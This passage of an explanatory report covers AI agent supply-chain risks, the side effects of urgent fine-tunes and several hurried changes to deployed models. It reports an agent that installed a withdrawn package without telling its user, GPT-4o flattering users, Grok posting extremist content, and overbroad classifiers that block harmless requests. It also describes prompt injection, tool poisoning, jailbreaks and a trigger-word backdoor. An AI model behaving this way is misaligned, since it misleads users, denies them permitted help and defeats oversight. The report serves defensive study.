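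Lagermann reported no malicious code among these changes, and most were probably routine improvements. But the program running in the fifth week was different from the one tested in the first. Frequent rebuilding also makes the server more likely to pick up a hijacked package, which may be online for only minutes or hours before someone removes it.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues, since one server in one lab is limited evidence. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, or at each new installation or build. The sample was not random, but it shows that the problem goes well beyond one badly configured workstation.

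Corelight then froze five servers. The team chose an exact state of the source code for each server and installed it once from a full list of package versions and their digital fingerprints. They then started each server without the launcher and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

Frozen software misses security updates. When the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known weaknesses every night and installs any fix the next morning. A firm with 20 frozen plug-ins would need someone to do this for all of them, and each fix would be another change to the configuration the firm had assessed.

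### Malicious and abandoned plug-ins

For its larger survey, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from the software registries npm and PyPI and from collections of MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code during installation or loading. Of the skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code during installation or loading. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would pass a skill whose only harmful content is written in English.

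These percentages describe flagged components, so they do not show how likely a randomly chosen plug-in is to be malicious. Ox also sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in its call for a new way of establishing trust in software. Ox reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw. This presumably means 82% of the malicious MCP servers, since it can hardly refer to all MCP servers. If so, most did not become malicious after approval, and a good review at installation could have caught them, while freezing them would only have preserved the malicious version.

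The other finding is that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own computers. The firm can't freeze these servers because it has no copy of the code. The publisher can change them at any time, and nobody outside the publisher can check what they are running.

An assessment can also go out of date when a plug-in stays the same, because people keep discovering weaknesses in old software that need fixing. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes research by Glow Labs, which read transcripts of real programming sessions and found agents installing MCP servers that their owners had abandoned. When a user asked for a connection to a well-known service, the agent would choose an old package, even where the service's owner offered a current one. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from its training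 data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package.

Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents do this. The packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. That figure overstates the number of users, since an agent or an automated system can download the same package many times, but the packages are clearly still in use.

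Glow found four serious weaknesses in the abandoned servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A planted instruction could make the agent start any other program instead of the browser, under the permission the user had given for browsing. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Nobody has reported an attack that used the weakness.

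Checking a package before installing it would help, but only if the agent acts on what it finds. In one session, an agent checked a package, learned that its owners had withdrawn their support, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at the security company Glow, lists four groups who could act: the companies that make the agents' software, the developers of the models, the owners of the packages and security companies. Cohen says security companies can act today without waiting for the others. Glow has an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right.

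### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a trusted plug-in became dangerous through an update. For about 11 hours, the marketplace for Cursor, a programming editor with AI features, delivered a tampered copy of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension as if it were a normal update. Up to 5,000 users received it.

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises Cursor's own later account, which is the fullest explanation. Cursor had given an access key to a supplier, Fireworks AI, which exposed it. The attacker used the key to copy records of old programming sessions, some of which contained further passwords and keys. The attacker used these to get into other Cursor systems, then used a stolen internal credential to place the tampered copy in the marketplace.

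Early reports named the wrong marketplace for the tampered extension. Phorion, the security company that found it, first placed it on Open VSX, a separate catalogue that several editors use, and corrected this a day later, according to Menow's *Claude Code*. Cursor has an interest in making the damage look limited, but others have confirmed parts of its account. Microsoft analysed the malicious code, and Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems had not been breached.

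The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It collected information about the computer and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access, but this failed on most machines because one step needed administrator rights. The code also left other programs behind, so removing the extension was not enough to clean the computer. A firm that only went back to the previous version would have appeared to be running the approved configuration while the machine was still infected.

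Claude's behaviour played no part in the attack, so a firm could have had excellent test results for the model that were just as accurate on 29 October as on the day before. Users could not have spotted an impostor either, because the extension was the official one in Cursor's own marketplace, according to Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Sharma added that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without a human choosing to.

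### Which remedies address which problem

Giving each tool the least permission it needs directly addresses borrowed access and limits the damage from almost every other problem. The firm could let the web tool open only its regular customers' sites. It could also have a separate agent, with no access to the mailbox, read web pages, which would break up the dangerous combination. After the Cursor incident, the consultancy Thoughtworks recommended that developers run their tools without unnecessary administrator rights and use access keys that expire quickly. But somebody has to keep the restrictions up to date. In the ForcedLeak case, the data went to an address that was still on Salesforce's approved list.

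Freezing a tool's version protects a firm against later changes, provided it freezes the dependencies too. A developer who had stayed on an earlier version of the Claude Code extension would have escaped the attack. So would one who waited a day before installing any update, since the tampered copy was online for only 11 hours. Thoughtworks suggests a short waiting period, with a faster route for verified urgent security fixes. Without verification, attackers could present their own code as an urgent fix. Freezing does not help with a plug-in that was malicious from the start or one that runs on the publisher's computers.

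Checks at run time look at what a tool is doing, so they can catch problems whatever the cause. Sharma argues that a system watching for unusual behaviour should have caught the tampered extension within seconds, because a programming tool has no reason to set up remote access. That seems plausible for such a blatant case, though Manifold is another security company. Harmful actions that look like normal work are much harder to spot. When an agent installs an abandoned server, security software detects a trusted program downloading a public package, which happens all the time. The check also has to come before the action, since nobody can recall a confidential email once it has been sent.

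Marketplace review is best suited to catching plug-ins that are malicious when they first appear, but when OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces, nine accepted it without review. Some catalogues do more. Docker (2025) ties every MCP server it builds to an exact version of the source code, so users can tell what they are running. After Corelight contacted the people responsible for the 23 servers it had identified, one company began checking new submissions for the same problem. But the copied skills that Zenity found would have passed review while they were still harmless, and in Cursor's case the attacker got into the marketplace itself.

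None of these measures shows how an agent behaves with an ability it did not have before. The firm still has to trace which claims the web tool affects and test the agent with the tool connected. It can reduce this work by removing tools that nobody uses. Going from 20 tools to 10 cuts the number of pairs from 190 to 45 and the number of triples from 1,140 to 120.

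## What else does an urgent fine-tune change besides the fault it was meant to fix?

Unlike a new tool, a fine-tune changes the model's weights, and experiments since 2023 have found that this can alter behaviour the training examples didn't cover. Refusals of harmful requests are especially easy to weaken. But the size of the effect varies a lot between models and training methods, and some of the reported damage was probably measurement error.

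Suppose the office agent starts putting salary details into draft replies whenever a sender claims to be from the payroll department. The firm's engineers spend an evening writing 200 examples in which the agent declines to give these details, and fine-tune the model overnight. In the morning the agent declines every payroll email they try, but they don't yet know what else has changed.

### Why a few examples affect other behaviour

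The weights that the engineers adjusted also help produce the model's replies to customers and its resistance to planted instructions, because the model has no separate group of weights for salary emails.

Training does not protect those other behaviours. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a fine-tune looks for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

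−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights and, in each example *i*, sᵢ is the instructions, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the engineers want. The sum covers only the 200 examples. One possible Δθ teaches the agent to protect salaries, and another teaches it to decline any email that mentions money. Both can score equally well, because none of the 200 examples tells them apart. The engineers can add examples of behaviour that should stay the same, but only for behaviour they have thought of.

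Fine-tuning may damage a model's safety more easily than its other skills. *SafeTune* (2026) describes safety as concentrated in a small part of the weights, which ordinary training for a task overwrites. It also cites work that found safety and ability hard to separate cleanly. If so, engineers could not protect safety simply by freezing those weights.

Companies get complaints that their models refuse legitimate questions about computer security. In an experiment that closely resembles an urgent fix for this problem, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Southern California trained two open models to stop refusing such questions (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). On Mistral 7B, refusals of cybersecurity prompts fell from 67% to 6%, as intended. Refusals of general safety prompts also fell, from 94% to 64%, although the training included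 no such prompts. The model's score on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, barely changed (59.7 to 59.4), so a check of its abilities would not have revealed the drop in safety refusals.

The same training lowered Qwen 7B's general safety refusals by only seven points. Loosening the general safety refusals did much more damage, and Mistral's refusals of prompts about bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. When the researchers added examples of refusals from the other areas to the training, refusals about cybersecurity recovered fully, but those about bias only reached 56.5%. The damage tended to spread between topics that the model represents in similar ways, so engineers may be able to guess which topics to check first.

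### Harmless training data that weakened refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

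Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which is a problem for a team with no time to tune its settings. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer 22.1% of the time.

Those models are now old, but the effect persists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to 75.4% on a Llama 3 model. On another version, the rate rose from 0% to 59.6%. The other skills the researchers measured declined far less.

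Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council got much milder results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 safety questions. Harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than when it started, and one had improved. Part of the difference may be that they used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, whereas the 75.4% came from training all the weights. An urgent fine-tune is likely to be short, so it could well stop when safety is worst.

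Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a flaw in the grading. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic grader marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The grading therefore counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

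In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's advice included electrocuting oneself and using violence to make quick money. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it.

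A team in a hurry may have another model write its fine-tuning examples and unknowingly train on some that are wrong. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice, which a hurried reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong in health advice, compared with 75% in code.

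One of the two main explanations comes from Wang and colleagues, who think the model learned many characters, including nasty ones, from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen the nasty ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by turning up just one.

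Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, the model gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to computer code, cut the misalignment by about half.

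If Wang and colleagues are right, a developer who has to check a fine-tune quickly could watch a few internal features for early warning. In their experiments, the dubious-character feature rose when only 5% of the data was bad, before behavioural tests detected a problem. Li and colleagues doubt that one warning sign works for every dataset. When they took a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. The experiments that turn features up and down are good evidence that those features can cause bad behaviour, but the distance result is more useful for choosing test prompts because it favours prompts that resemble the training data.

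Better training settings may not prevent these side effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules for one narrow task. They found no strong run in which the model learned the task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

### How much it varies between models

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored the shift in each behaviour as (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is its rate before the fine-tune and *r*′ its rate after. A rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, because it is half of the possible rise from 10% to 100%.

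Average shifts ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. The two newest models, Qwen and Gemma 4 31B, had the smallest average shifts, which is encouraging. But the training method changed only some parts of each layer, and because of Qwen's unusual design it may have left much of that model untouched, which could explain Qwen's result. Gemma's average shift was only 0.079, but its shift in deception was 0.425.

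Averages and single scores can mislead. Most studies report only the share of misaligned answers to the handful of questions that Betley and colleagues used. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

### Repairs that hide the problem

Some results suggest that a bad fine-tune is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example restored fine-tuned models to their earlier level of safety without making them less useful.

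In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, so it is unclear how many other quick repairs have the same weakness.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that repaired models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model passed the standard questions almost perfectly, but when the instructions asked for answers in a code template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. That rate is small, but the firm's limit for leaks is 0.01%.

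Mixing the good and bad data together hid more of the misalignment. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 22.3% with the code template. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the template was 31.2%. A firm could fine-tune its agent, test it, and bring out a hidden problem months later by adding a template to the agent's instructions.

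### Updating the safety classifier instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and update the classifier that guards it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They took six jailbreak techniques and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each technique, and the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on these and on harmless requests.

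After the defender had seen one example of each technique, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions that the defender had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The generated variations accounted for much of the reduction, since about 12% of attacks succeeded without them and about 1.3% with them. Filters that search for fixed patterns of text also worked well on the known attacks but did worse on the modified ones.

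Newer work has tested repeated updates. The classifier in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack. It kept a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts (F1 combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right), so it had not forgotten much. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier that was updated six times while in use. The paper warns that fixed benchmarks miss threats that are newer than they are, so a good score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the classifier can handle the attack that prompted the update.

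Rapid response depends on noticing the attack, so it suits faults that do only a little harm each time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, since an attack has to succeed before the defender can learn from it.

### Harmless requests that a quick fix blocks

Peng and colleagues reported only a small rise in refusals of harmless requests. But they measured it on ordinary questions to ChatGPT, few of which look like jailbreaks, and a fix is most likely to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

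Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied those requests in *PatchBench*. They tested activation steering, a quick fix that alters a model's internal activity while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. For each harmful prompt that a model had actually answered, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure, and five reused its alarming words.

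One method raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the harmful prompts and variants from 31.2% to 81.5%, but it also cut the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so a general test would not have revealed the problem. A cruder method left Gemma 3 4B answering 28.4% of its harmless neighbouring prompts. Among the best results, a third method brought Qwen 2.5 3B's refusals of harmful prompts and variants to 92.5% while the model still answered 94.2% of the harmless neighbouring prompts, although its MMLU score fell by almost five points.

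These figures show that a fix with only a small side effect on ordinary questions, as Peng and colleagues found, could still have a large one on requests that resemble the ones the fix targets. In the firm's case, the agent might now decline to tell a job applicant the salary in the firm's own advertisement. Because the figures come from steering, they don't show how often an updated classifier or a fine-tune would block such requests.

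### Four urgent fixes compared

The firm could have responded to the payroll fault in four ways. The speeds below are rough estimates and leave out testing.

| Fix | Speed | Side effects | Reversal | Evidence left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes | May shift other behaviour, or bring out a problem left by an earlier fine-tune | Restore the old text | Permission tests, and tests of the model without instructions |
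| New or updated safety classifier | Hours to days | Blocks some harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the fault | Switch it off or restore the old one | Permission tests, and all tests of the model without the classifier |
| Fine-tune | Hours to days | May change any behaviour, including refusals | Reload the old weights, which brings the fault back | Only evidence about things outside the model |
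| Rollback | Minutes, if the old configuration is still available | Old faults return and users lose improvements | Reinstall the newer version | The whole earlier safety case, if everything else goes back too |

Rollback is usually the best choice if the fault arrived with a recent update and the firm kept the earlier version. It doesn't help if the fault was always there. New instructions are quick to try, but determined attackers may get around them. Peng and colleagues also tested a defence that adds protective text to each prompt. It beat the fine-tuned classifier when neither had generated variations to learn from, but extra variations barely improved it.

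For the payroll fault, a classifier that blocks drafts containing salary figures is probably the best emergency measure. Classifiers work less well when no single answer looks wrong, as when a model flatters its users a little in every conversation. A fine-tune can address faults like that, but it destroys more evidence than the other options, so it makes more sense as the lasting repair, with another fix in place while the firm tests it.

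### The smallest test set before use

The morning after the overnight fine-tune, the agent declined every payroll email. It would have done the same if it had learned to decline all emails about money, or if it had also lost its resistance to planted instructions. Tests of the repaired fault cannot distinguish these cases. In the experiments by Mushtaq and colleagues and by Canesse and colleagues, the targeted behaviour improved a great deal while the models became clearly worse in other ways.

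Before using the new model, the firm should test at least the following:

- The repaired fault in forms that the training did not include, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings.
- Harmless requests that resemble the fault, such as the job applicant's question.
- Every behaviour that the safety case relies on, including resistance to planted instructions, and harmful requests on subjects that the training did not cover. Each behaviour needs its own score.
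- Prompts in the same format as the training examples, on unrelated subjects, with the instructions that the agent will really have.
- Ordinary work and general ability, including whether the answers make sense. Domingues and colleagues treat a drop of more than five percentage points in ability as a warning that apparent misalignment may partly be incompetence.

The firm should run every test on both the old and the new model. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, models already behaved deceptively in 46% to 70% of cases before any fine-tune, so a high rate afterwards would not by itself show that the fine-tune caused the deception. The number of test prompts depends on how rare a failure the firm needs to rule out, which a later section covers.

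People should read some of the answers too. When Li and colleagues compared an automatic grader's scores with human scores on 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.6. Adding an automatic grader from a different company would help to catch the first one's biases.

These tests would probably miss deliberate sabotage of the training data. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when those requests ended with three secret words. The firm can best protect itself by knowing who wrote the 200 examples.

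A firm can prepare most of the prompts before anything goes wrong, because only the variants, the harmless neighbours and the prompts in the training format depend on the particular fault. Canesse and colleagues had a language model write the variants and harmless neighbours from a fixed template, so a firm that prepares such a template in advance could have its prompts ready before the overnight training finishes.

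## What happened when AI companies changed deployed models in a hurry?

Three cases are unusually well documented: OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, xAI's change to Grok in July 2025 and Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI and xAI each released a faulty change and had to correct it within days. Anthropic withdrew its model because of a US government order and built new safeguards while it was offline. Only Anthropic's change began as an urgent fix. OpenAI's update was routine, and the company hurried only afterwards, to correct it.

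### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The next update was meant to help the model make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, not to fix a fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff tested such adjustments separately and then combined them into one model.

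Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and adding a signal reduces the relative weight of the others. Each change had looked like an improvement alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

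Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too nice to ordinary ones.

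OpenAI's staff also talked to the model at length, in what they call "vibe checks". Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had not told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more worried about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has an entire section against it.

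The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups as one measure of whether the model had improved, so flattering users would be rewarded in training and also count as improvement in the test.

OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impression and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

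By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and it says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

Changing the instructions made it harder for outsiders to work out the cause. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and to have found wording that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's explanation concerns the training, but the instructions and the training could both have contributed.

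OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as a reason to block a launch, even if its only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even small changes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

### Grok's 16 hours

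Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some of the code that feeds the bot. Grok was soon praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories.

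xAI blamed the second change. By its account, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the new code unexpectedly brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok then drew directly on those posts, even when they contained extremist views, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. It is unclear why xAI changed the code that night or what it tested first.

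xAI's first response was to delete posts and block hate speech before Grok could publish it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It then stopped the public account from replying, after the faulty code had been live for 16 hours. People could still talk to Grok privately. xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

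The company's explanation is plausible, but Musk gave two others. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July he posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). If the problem was in the model itself, deleting old instructions would remove a trigger but leave the underlying tendency.

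All these explanations could be partly right, since new instructions can bring out a problem left by training. xAI could find out which ones are by restoring one change at a time in a closed test. Outsiders can't run that test, and their guesses are less reliable because two changes happened within a few days.

### Fable 5's broad safeguards at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public. When its safety classifiers block a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

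Anthropic could not yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones very precisely, so it chose to block too much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company calls the probably harmless requests it blocks anyway a "safety margin", which it made much larger than in any earlier launch.

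In biology, the classifier blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the alternative as delaying the release by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Instead, they refined it after the release, rewriting its rules with advice from experts and then retraining it. In August, the new version reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Because of the early launch, people with ordinary health questions had been getting the weaker model for two months.

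Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, drew about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.

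In another test, the company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed. But it used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards, so the result is better evidence about the safeguards than about the more capable model behind them. A different partner did test the final launch version.

Anthropic said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expected people to find some.

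### The order of 12 June

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards within three days. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, though customers could still use its other models.

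The administration and Anthropic describe that day very differently. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

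The government has not published the order or its reasons, as Just Security pointed out, so accounts of the reasons come from leaks and testimony. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) draws on a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. CyberScoop reports the reasoning that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

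In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was asked in Congress about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the risk assessment to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not need to.

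The legal basis is also doubtful. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies usually give customers remote access to a model rather than exporting it, and that the regulations don't cover remote access.

### How much the bypass exposed

Anthropic believes the bypass exposed no ability unique to its new models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave the same work to other models to check. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only work within its safety margin, which is routine defensive work that it blocks as a precaution.

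Administration officials described a much worse problem. According to Fox Business, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities.

The public evidence favours Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and the government has released nothing that demonstrates the broader claim. But if a small model can find the same flaws, Anthropic's comparison shows only that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. It does not show what the same technique would have produced on software with harder-to-find flaws, which was presumably what worried the officials.

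### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier while the model was offline. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

This figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new ones. A classifier that blocks 99% of requests may also stop fewer than 99% of attackers, because they can try repeatedly. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This calculation is a simplification, because real attempts are not independent and Anthropic also monitors for repeated misuse.

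The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Programmers were getting the weaker model more often because of a bypass that, in the company's opinion, had given attackers nothing new.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, the government's order took offline safeguards that its own testers rated highly. But Anthropic doesn't say when the researchers reached this judgement, and it may have been during the suspension.

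On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests something had changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish whether the classifier or some other assurance had led the government to lift the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests.

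### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

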